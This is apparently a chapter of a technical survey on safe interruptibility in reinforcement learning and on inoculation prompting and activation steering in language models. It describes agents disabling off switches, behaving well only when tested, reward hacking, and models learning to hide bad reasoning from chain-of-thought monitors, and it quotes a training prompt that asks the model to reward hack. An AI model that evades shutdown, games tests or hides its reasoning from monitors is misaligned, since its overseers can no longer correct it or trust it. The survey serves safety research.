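All this depends on the robot recording what it actually did. If it logs "carry" for every trip on which it tried to carry a box, the value of carrying falls to 5, and a Q-learning robot stays in too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that when a safety module blocks an action, the value estimator should learn from the executed action and not only from the proposed one. A Q-learning robot designed this way ignores the safety module.

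A mechanised graph shows the difference between the algorithms. Kenton and colleagues draw one for a system whose decisions a human can override. Each decision affects the world only through a chance variable, the action that is finally carried out. That variable's mechanism has an arrow into the system's decision rule, because a system that plays best responses has to take the overrides into account. Q-learning instead finds the best rule for a world without overrides, so for a Q-learning robot the arrow is missing. The robot's final policy is then the same whether the overrides start before or after training, so the pre-policy and post-policy answers must agree.

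### Which algorithms are safely interruptible

Orseau and Armstrong write π for the robot's own policy and π_INT for the one it follows during an interruption. The policy that the robot actually follows is then

θI × π_INT + (1 − θI) × π

The number I is between 0 and 1 and depends on the situation. For example, it might be 1 whenever the robot receives a stop signal. The number θ caps how reliably the robot obeys. An algorithm is safely interruptible if, for any I and any π_INT, θ can rise to 1 over time while π approaches optimal behaviour for a world in which nobody interrupts the robot again.

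The cap is there because the robot needs practice. If the operator stopped every trip and the robot always obeyed, it would never carry a box and never find out that carrying is worth 10. In one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, θ is 1 − c/log t after t steps, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, the robot would still ignore about 14% of stop signals after 1,000 steps and 7% after a million. A smaller c makes the robot more obedient, but it then gets less practice at whatever the operator keeps stopping. (In the rain example the robot gets enough practice anyway, because the operator stops only half of its trips.)

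*Safely Interruptible Agents* proves these results:

- Q-learning is safely interruptible.
- Sarsa is not, even in a weaker sense that only requires the robot's shortfall to vanish on average over time.
- Safe Sarsa is safely interruptible.
- A theoretical agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment is safely interruptible in the weaker sense, after small changes to how it explores. No real computer could run this agent, but Orseau and Armstrong use it to answer the worry that a superintelligent agent would inevitably resist being shut down.

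The results for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume that the world has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and that rewards are bounded. The robot must also try every action in every state infinitely often, despite the interruptions, while its random exploration fades to zero. Its updates must shrink over time, but not so fast that learning stops early.

The proof for Sarsa uses a small world where the robot can earn 0.9 per step with no risk of interruption, or 1 per step by passing through a state where the operator may interrupt it. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, the first option is worth 1.8 in total, and the second is worth 2 if there are no interruptions. Once the robot obeys interruptions at least half the time, the second option is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to take the 0.9 and avoid the only state where the operator could interrupt it.

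These guarantees hold in the limit, so a designer can't use them to predict how long a robot will take to recover from the effect of its interruptions. They also require that the chance of an interruption depend only on what the robot can observe. Suppose the robot can't tell whether it is raining, and rain ruins any box it carries, so a rainy trip would earn 0 even if the operator didn't stop it. Without interruptions, trips would then average 5, and the robot should stay in. But the operator stops every rainy trip, so the robot carries boxes only on dry days, and Q-learning still values carrying at 10.

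*Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that the method works only if the robot's obedience rises slowly enough. It instead proposes moving the interrupted agent into a simulation, where it believes it is still working and earning reward.

Ignoring interruptions is harder to define when there are several robots. Suppose a second robot waits at the door to unload whatever the first one brings in. When the operator stops the first robot, no box arrives, and the second robot learns from this as a fact about its environment, even if it uses Q-learning. The interruptions are therefore post-policy for the first robot and pre-policy for the second. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies the problem of interrupting several learners at once.

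### Overrides that depend on the whole policy

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the analysis to many other kinds of override. The usual model in reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. They add a function

P_A(a | π, s)

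which gives the probability that the robot carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. In an ordinary decision process this is just π(a | s), the probability that the policy chooses a. A modified-action Markov decision process allows it to be anything. It could describe a supervisor, a worn-out motor or the errors that creep in when engineers compress a policy to fit on cheaper hardware. Because the function depends on the whole of π, it can also describe a supervisor who inspects the policy before deciding whether to let the robot act.

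| What the algorithm optimises | Example | What the policy allows for |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward, by trying out whole policies | Evolution strategies | Overrides now and later |
| Highest value of any next action | Q-learning | No overrides |
| Value of the next action under the robot's own policy | Virtual Sarsa | No overrides |
| Value of the next action actually carried out | Empirical Sarsa | Later overrides, but not one of the current action |

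Virtual Sarsa works on the same principle as Safe Sarsa, and Empirical Sarsa is the ordinary version of Sarsa. Langlois and Everitt prove that the three algorithms that use tables of values converge if the robot tries every action in every state infinitely often. For Empirical Sarsa, the proof also requires that a solution exists. There may be none, for example if a supervisor replaces an action only when the policy is certain to choose it. Evolution strategies search for the best policy for the world with overrides, but can get stuck on one that is only better than similar policies.

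Earlier experiments had suggested that whether an algorithm ignores overrides depends on whether it learns the value of the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or of a different one, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it evaluates the robot's own current policy and still ignores overrides.

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms on a task whose reward has a flaw that a robot can exploit. The robot chooses whether to do the task in simulation or for real, but 10% of the time it ends up in the other setting. In simulation, it earns 0 for completing the task and 1 for exploiting the flaw; for real, it earns 2 and 3 respectively. Before the robot acts for real, a supervisor tests its policy in simulation. If the robot exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the task and the robot gets −3. Every algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its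 training runs. The averages in the table follow from these rules.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | For real | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Real task | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real task | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

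A robot that chose the real task and always completed it honestly would average 1.8. Q-learning began with this policy because of how it broke ties, and training made it worse. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in the test and exploit the flaw outside it. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable despite their low scores, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious. That is true if someone investigates why the supervisor keeps aborting and corrects the reward, but otherwise the robot will keep trying and failing indefinitely.

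They also used two small grid worlds from earlier work. In one, a supervisor may stop the robot on its way to a goal unless it first makes a detour to disable its off switch. In the other, the robot can drink some whisky for a small reward, after which it makes random moves most of the time. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. (Virtual Sarsa sometimes changed its mind about the switch during training, which Langlois and Everitt put down to a fixed learning rate.)

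A designer can get good behaviour in both worlds by choosing which move the robot logs. If it logs the move it attempted after drinking, Q-learning treats the stumbling as part of the environment, and the robot learns to avoid the whisky. If it logs the move it made when the supervisor stopped it, Q-learning ignores the off switch. This works only for overrides that depend solely on what the policy does in the current state, so it doesn't help with a supervisor who tests the whole policy in simulation.

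### What each choice costs

In the warehouse, the reward a robot loses by ignoring interruptions depends on how common they are. If the operator stops a share p of trips, going out earns 10(1 − p) on average. A robot that takes interruptions into account goes out when p is below 0.4, just like one that ignores them. When p is above 0.4, it stays in and earns 10p − 4 more on average than the robot that ignores interruptions, which still goes out. The difference is 1 when the operator stops half of trips and 6 when the operator stops them all. The operator also has to keep fetching the robot from the rain, which isn't included in the reward.

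The fitted robot does worse if the interruptions end. Suppose the warehouse builds a covered path to the boxes. The robot that ignored interruptions earns 10 per trip immediately, whereas the fitted one stays in and earns 6 until it happens to go out often enough to notice the change. Langlois and Everitt give the example of a supervisor who keeps a self-driving car on the road during training but won't be there afterwards, so a fitted policy might come to rely on corrections that then stop.

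A robot that ignores interruptions is also easier to predict. The designer only needs to work out the best policy for the task, and that policy stays the same if the operator becomes stricter or more lenient. Predicting a fitted policy requires knowing when the operator will intervene and every way the robot could avoid being interrupted, including ways the designer hasn't thought of. But the reward an indifferent robot earns still depends on the operator, and it can be very low.

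*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends shutdown mechanisms that work outside an agent's reasoning and that the agent can't tamper with. A robot with such a mechanism couldn't disable its switch, but it could still avoid interruptions by staying indoors.

Sometimes a designer wants the robot to adapt to interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that gets shut down at 2 am every night. It shouldn't resist, but it should first finish what it is doing or put down any box it is carrying, which requires a policy that takes the shutdown into account. They suggest that this may need a completely different solution. Interruptions can also provide information about what the operator wants. *MILE* (2025) models when and how people intervene and uses that model to train a robot's policy, although it assumes that people have an accurate idea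 of what the robot would otherwise do.

### Evidence from large models

No direct test of these theorems on a large model has turned up from 2025 or 2026. It is also unclear what the theorems would predict, because developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from a table of values. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested one, REINFORCE, on a small problem where the override favoured the actions the policy was least likely to choose. REINFORCE behaved differently from the other four algorithms and received the least reward, and they left the explanation to future work.

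Recent studies of interruption mostly test models that have already been trained. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts a shutdown request into a recorded task and checks whether the agent stops, postpones the shutdown or refuses. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) finds that even capable web agents often keep acting on outdated assumptions after a user changes the task. These tests can show how a model responds to an interruption, but not whether a different training algorithm would have changed that response. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) leaves training with interruptions to future work.

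*VAM* (2026) trains a language model under a constraint, using chess. The model sees a list of the moves it may make, and choosing any other move ends the attempt. Since the list can change from one attempt to the next, the model can learn a single policy that follows whichever list it sees. The model therefore observes the constraint, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model adapts to overrides it can't see in advance.

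The closest comparison is with length limits in reinforcement learning, where developers cut off any answer that exceeds a set number of tokens (words or pieces of words). A cut-off answer usually counts as a failure, but some developers leave these answers out of the update, which they call masking. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two approaches using a model with 7 billion parameters and a limit of about 8,000 tokens. When cut-offs counted as failures, the model soon learned to keep its answers within the limit. Under one form of masking, it reached the limit increasingly often, and its overall accuracy in training fell even though the answers it finished became more accurate. *Part I* (2025), with a limit of 20,000 tokens, and *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) also find that masking leads to longer answers.

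The masked model resembles the robot that keeps going out in the rain, but unlike Q-learning, masking discards the interrupted attempts. Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is likely to introduce its own bias. For example, a long-winded method that finishes only one time in ten, but is always right when it does, would look perfect.

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) finds that the better choice between masking cut-off answers and counting them as failures depends on how tight the token limit is. Masking helped with a limit of 8,000 tokens, which cut off about 30% of answers at the start of training. *DAPO* (2025) also reports that masking made training more stable. But at 32,000 tokens, the AceReason model did better when cut-offs counted as failures, scoring 48.0% on a coding benchmark against 45.1% with masking. With the limit doubled for testing, the scores were 48.7% and 45.7%. On one set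 of maths problems the lead was at most 1.2 points, which could be chance.

So the model adapted to the limit lost nothing when the limit was relaxed, unlike the warehouse robot when the interruptions end. This is probably because the model had learned to write more concisely, which is still useful when there is more room, whereas the robot had given up the better job.

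## Instructing or steering a language model during or after training

A limit on answer length changes which answers earn reward during training. A developer can instead change what the model reads or alter its internal activity, either during training or after the weights are fixed. In several experiments, the timing reversed the effect. Telling a model to behave badly while it trains on examples of bad behaviour can make it behave better afterwards, but giving it the same instruction after training makes it behave worse.

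### Asking for bad behaviour during training

Developers often fine-tune a language model by training it further on example prompts and responses. The examples may teach something unwanted along with something useful. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems with correct answers written in capitalised Spanish. The model then used Spanish and capitals on unrelated prompts. When they instead put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out of the tests, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They call this technique inoculation prompting.

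Tan and colleagues also tested this method on emergent misalignment, where a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave in other ways. For example, a model that learns to write code with security holes may also start giving dangerous medical advice. They used three sets of training examples: insecure code, answers that exploit flaws in their scoring, and odd tastes in art and music. In all three cases, training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad misbehaviour in tests without the instruction. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

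The content of the instruction mattered. For insecure code, an instruction that mentioned hidden errors in the model's code worked, but a very similar one that only described the model as writing code for users did not.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, had the same idea independently and tested it on smaller models.

| Model | What the examples taught | What the instruction asked for |
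|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | Code that passes the one visible test and fails others | Code that works only on that test |
| Llama 3 8B | Higher ratings for restaurant reviews that mention ambiance | The same bias |
| Gemma 2B | Agreeing with the user's answers to maths problems | Behaving as if the user is right |
| Qwen 2 7B | Persuasive but rude replies on Reddit | Mean or harassing replies |

With suitable wording, the instruction reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four settings, usually with little loss of the useful skill. In the coding task, two of the four instructions produced a model that solved more problems correctly than it had before fine-tuning, even though every training example showed cheating. Unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid the programming language C#, worked much less well. The method was also sensitive to small changes in wording. In the maths task, "Behave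 as if the above solution is correct" became far less effective when "Respond" replaced "Behave".

For the reversal, we also need to know what happens when the instruction comes back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. The instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".

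| Instruction in training | Instruction in the test | Model says its name is Hitler | Misaligned answers to other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 31% | 11% |
| Yes | No | Almost never | 6% |
| Yes | Yes | Nearly 100% | 13% |

Using the instruction only in training lowered both rates, and restoring it for the test raised them again. The method failed in one of ten training runs, which Dubiński and colleagues left out of these figures. When they instead trained without an instruction and tested various instructions afterward, some raised the rates and others lowered them. The near-100% figure therefore seems to depend on the training as well as on the instruction's meaning.

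The reversal isn't always complete. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that inoculation cut emergent misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and that some of the protection remained even when the test included the instruction.

### Why it might work

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the example responses more probable, and the push is stronger for responses that the model currently gives a low probability. Suppose a model can either cheat or solve a problem honestly, and the example response shows cheating. The push on the score for cheating is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives to cheating. This factor is 0.95 if p is 5%, but only 0.1 if p is 90%. If an instruction already makes cheating probable, training therefore changes the weights less.

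Wichers and colleagues turn this idea into a formula:

later trait = original trait + k × (trait in the examples − trait the instruction already produces)

The first term describes the model without the instruction after fine-tuning, and the second describes it without the instruction before fine-tuning. The factor k is the share of what the model learns with the instruction that carries over to prompts without it. The formula assumes that training continues until the model matches the examples when given the instruction.

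As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model cheats on 5% of problems normally and on 85% when told to cheat, and that 95% of the training examples contain cheating.

| Added to the training prompts | Later cheating without it, if k = 1 | Later cheating without it, if k = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 95% |
| An unrelated sentence | 95% | 50% |
| An instruction to cheat | 15% | 10% |

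At deployment, the instruction has the opposite effect, raising cheating from 5% to 85% in the original model and from 10% or 15% to 95% in the inoculated one.

When k is below 1, even an unrelated sentence offers some protection, because the model partly learns to cheat only when it sees that sentence. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) finds that fixed, arbitrary prompts can have this effect, and that it also weakens traits the developer wants to keep. In the formula, a useful skill would also carry over by only half. Part of inoculation's apparent success may therefore come from testing the model on prompts that differ from its training prompts.

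Several results support the idea that the instruction must produce the behaviour itself. In four tests by Wichers and colleagues, instructions that brought out the bad behaviour more strongly before fine-tuning usually worked better in training, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. Tan and colleagues taught a Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish about as well as asking for Spanish directly. The effect was weaker in a matching experiment with a character called Alice, who wrote in capitals.

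Other results fit the formula less well. None of the instructions made Qwen 2 7B cheat on the coding task before fine-tuning, perhaps because nobody had trained that version to follow instructions. They still reduced its cheating afterwards, although the formula with k = 1 predicts no benefit in this case. A lower k would predict one, but then unrelated instructions should have worked equally well, and they didn't. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also reports that instructions often fail to produce emergent misalignment before training, possibly because the model refuses harmful requests.

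The formula does explain a common side effect, in which asking for one trait during training also stops the model from learning a related trait. When Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on playful, brief responses, asking for brevity during training removed almost all the brevity from the model's later responses but kept the playfulness. When the training responses were playful and empathetic, asking for playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy. Playful responses tend to be empathetic, so the instruction had already produced some of both.

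In a comment on the forum post *Inoculation prompting*, someone who had been on the project from the start says the original theory was that the instruction keeps the model obedient by matching the behaviour that training rewards. The commenter now thinks the instruction works by making the model behave worse than the training data. On this view, the term in brackets in the formula is negative, so training reduces the bad behaviour.

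### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

The experiments so far used fixed examples, but in reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses. It may learn reward hacking, or earning reward without doing the intended task, for example by making a program exit before the tests can fail.

According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that inoculation substantially reduced emergent misalignment in reinforcement learning of the kind Anthropic uses for its products. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Anthropic's risk reports describe using the technique to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The instructions can be quite general. For example, one in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) includes the sentence "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity", with the explanation that this will help developers understand their training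 tasks.

Mallen asks in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* why general instructions work in reinforcement learning when fine-tuning on fixed examples seems to need specific ones. A plausible reason is that in reinforcement learning the model writes its responses with the instruction in its prompt, so whatever it does is already probable given that instruction. Fixed examples may contain kinds of cheating that a general request to misbehave would rarely produce.

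Later results in reinforcement learning vary widely. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time in training, when the prompt pointed it out, and almost never after the researchers removed that part of the prompt. In the coding tasks of *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), inoculated models still hacked in 23% to 45% of cases on average, depending on the system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message). They also missed most of the accuracy gain that training should have produced. That paper proposes a rival method, so its results may be biased against inoculation, but Wong and colleagues, cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, also found only partial protection.

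Dubiński and colleagues came closer to reinforcement learning by having GPT-4.1 write its own training examples, which were obviously false answers to trivia questions. When the test included the training instruction again, 11.6% of the model's answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the examples.

Suppressing bad behaviour may also not be enough, because a model can stop flattering people without starting to tell them the right answer. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the maths test to prevent shortcuts and found that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim.

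### Steering a model's activations

Developers can also intervene on a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes text. *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, describes directions in these activations that correspond to traits such as flattery or making things up. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers find a direction by averaging the activations separately for responses with and without the trait, then subtracting one average from the other.

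Subtracting this vector from the activations at run time suppresses the trait. In preventative steering, developers instead add the vector during fine-tuning and stop adding it when training ends. Because the added vector already pushes the model towards the trait, the weights don't have to change as much to fit the examples.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared steering during training with steering after training on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned the model on 1,000 new facts, each phrased in 20 ways, which also made it more likely to make things up. They adjusted both kinds of steering until this tendency returned to its original level.

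| Model | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6% |
| After fine-tuning, no steering | 93% |
| Vector subtracted at run time | 37% |
| Vector added during fine-tuning | 79% |

Run-time steering also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test, whereas steering during training barely changed the score. The score also hardly changed when Chen and Arditi steered the model while training it on harmless medical data.

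The two remedies push in opposite directions, so this experiment doesn't test the same change both during training and at run time. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) finds that steering towards misalignment at run time causes it in all 16 domains tested. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), steering a fine-tuned Gemma model in one direction at run time increased misalignment, and steering it in the other direction reduced it. So pushing towards a bad trait seems to reduce it later if done in training but increase it if done at run time, though the evidence comes from different models and traits.

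Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results for steering during training in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on examples of flattery or invention, which raised the trait to between 89% and 100%. Even with the strongest preventative steering, flattery remained at 28% to 76% and invention at 70% to 95%. Chen and Arditi steered every layer of the network, while Tang and colleagues steered one, which may explain some of the difference. The training examples also differed.

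Steering against invented answers had a much larger effect on safety. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one benchmark fell from 72% to 4%. Fine-tuning on invented answers seems to have weakened the model's refusals, and the steering may have countered that damage. But steering against flattery made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct slightly less safe on the same benchmark, with successful requests rising from 8% to 12%. General knowledge scores stayed almost level in both cases, so they did not reveal these changes. Each figure comes from a single training run.

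Tang and colleagues couldn't make a fair comparison with run-time steering because they applied the steering to the original models, which already showed much less of either trait.

### How far this fits a causal game

None of these studies uses causal games, so the mapping is our own. The prompt is a chance variable, the model's response is a decision, and the training score is a utility. The weights determine the decision rule. Adding an instruction to the training prompts changes the prompt's mechanism before training fixes that rule, whereas adding it at deployment changes the prompt itself afterward.

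Inoculation differs from an ordinary pre-policy change because the developer removes the instruction before using the model, whereas a pre-policy change is still in force when the agent acts. Inoculation is closer to the reward that the designer offered Alice and then withdrew. In the true pre-policy case, the model has the instruction both in training and in use, and in the Hitler experiment that model gave the unwanted name nearly every time. The opposite effects therefore come from comparing a change made early and then withdrawn with one made late.

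If every training prompt contains the instruction, the training score doesn't depend on what the model would do without it. Any rule for prompts without the instruction is then a best response, just as any rule for graduates was a best response for the firm in the job market when nobody studied. So best response doesn't explain which rule the model learns either. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, still produces one particular rule, which depends on the starting weights and on how changes for one kind of prompt spread to others.

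We could instead write a rationality relation that lists the rules training might produce. It would need to take the starting weights and training method as inputs and allow for chance. When Dubiński and colleagues tested the inoculated models with "When roleplaying, be funny!", some never said they were Hitler and others said so up to 90% of the time, even though the training data and instruction were the same.

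These fine-tuning experiments also have no second strategic agent to respond to the model's new rule, whereas in the road network other drivers respond when a road closes. The reversal therefore has a different cause. It doesn't contradict the result that a lone optimiser can't lose by adapting, because that result concerns the optimiser's own payoff. Here that payoff is the training score, and the bad behaviour matters only to the developer.

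The mapping still helps to separate changes that can alter the weights from changes that can't. It doesn't predict how the weights will change.

### Fixed weights can still respond to news

A language model with frozen weights can still act differently when its input changes, just as a skipper with a fixed policy sails on calm days and stays in port on rough ones.

Suppose a shop uses a language model to handle complaints and lets it issue refunds of up to £100. The shop then lowers the limit to £50. If the shop changes only the payment software, the model will go on promising £100 until it sees a payment fail. If the shop also states the new limit in the prompt, the model can offer £50 from the first conversation, without any training.

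Whether the second change is pre-policy depends on how we define the policy. If the policy is the rule that the weights fix for responding to every possible prompt, the new limit is just another observation. If the policy is the plan that the model forms within one conversation, the change is pre-policy, because the model learns of the limit before choosing the plan. Either definition works if we use it consistently, but frozen weights alone don't imply that the model can't adapt.

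Run-time steering changes how the model turns a prompt into a response, so it replaces the decision rule instead of giving the existing rule a new input.

Training can also change what a prompt does. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction to be malicious and evil. Harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" then produced misaligned answers. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code, so checking them before fine-tuning would not have revealed the problem.

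### Testing again after a change

A test of a model under one set of conditions may not predict its behaviour under another, even if the difference looks minor. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned. When the system prompt included an instruction to format answers as code, 25% were misaligned.

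Further training on good examples reduces this problem but may not remove it. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt, about ten times as often as without it.

Developers who use inoculation should therefore test the model with the instruction, without it, and with prompts that resemble it or mean the opposite. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), bringing back a cue from training raised a measure of misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51, and negating the training instruction often still produced bad behaviour. Developers can choose which prompts to test by comparing their activations with those from the training prompts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that the prompts most likely to bring a behaviour back produce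 similar activations, and that comparing activations predicts this better than comparing wording.

The same applies to constraints. If the shop tests its model with the £50 limit and then retrains it to close more complaints under that limit, the first test no longer describes the model in use. Depending on the reward and the algorithm, the new model might learn to offer less, or to issue two £50 refunds. The shop could find out which by testing it again with the limit in place, and could test it without the limit to see what happens if the payment software fails.

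Retraining can also make a monitoring method unreliable. If automated graders see a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) during reinforcement learning and reward reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while still behaving badly. A monitor that used to catch the bad behaviour may then miss it. This is a reason to hide the chain of thought from the graders, a precaution that OpenAI discusses in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026).
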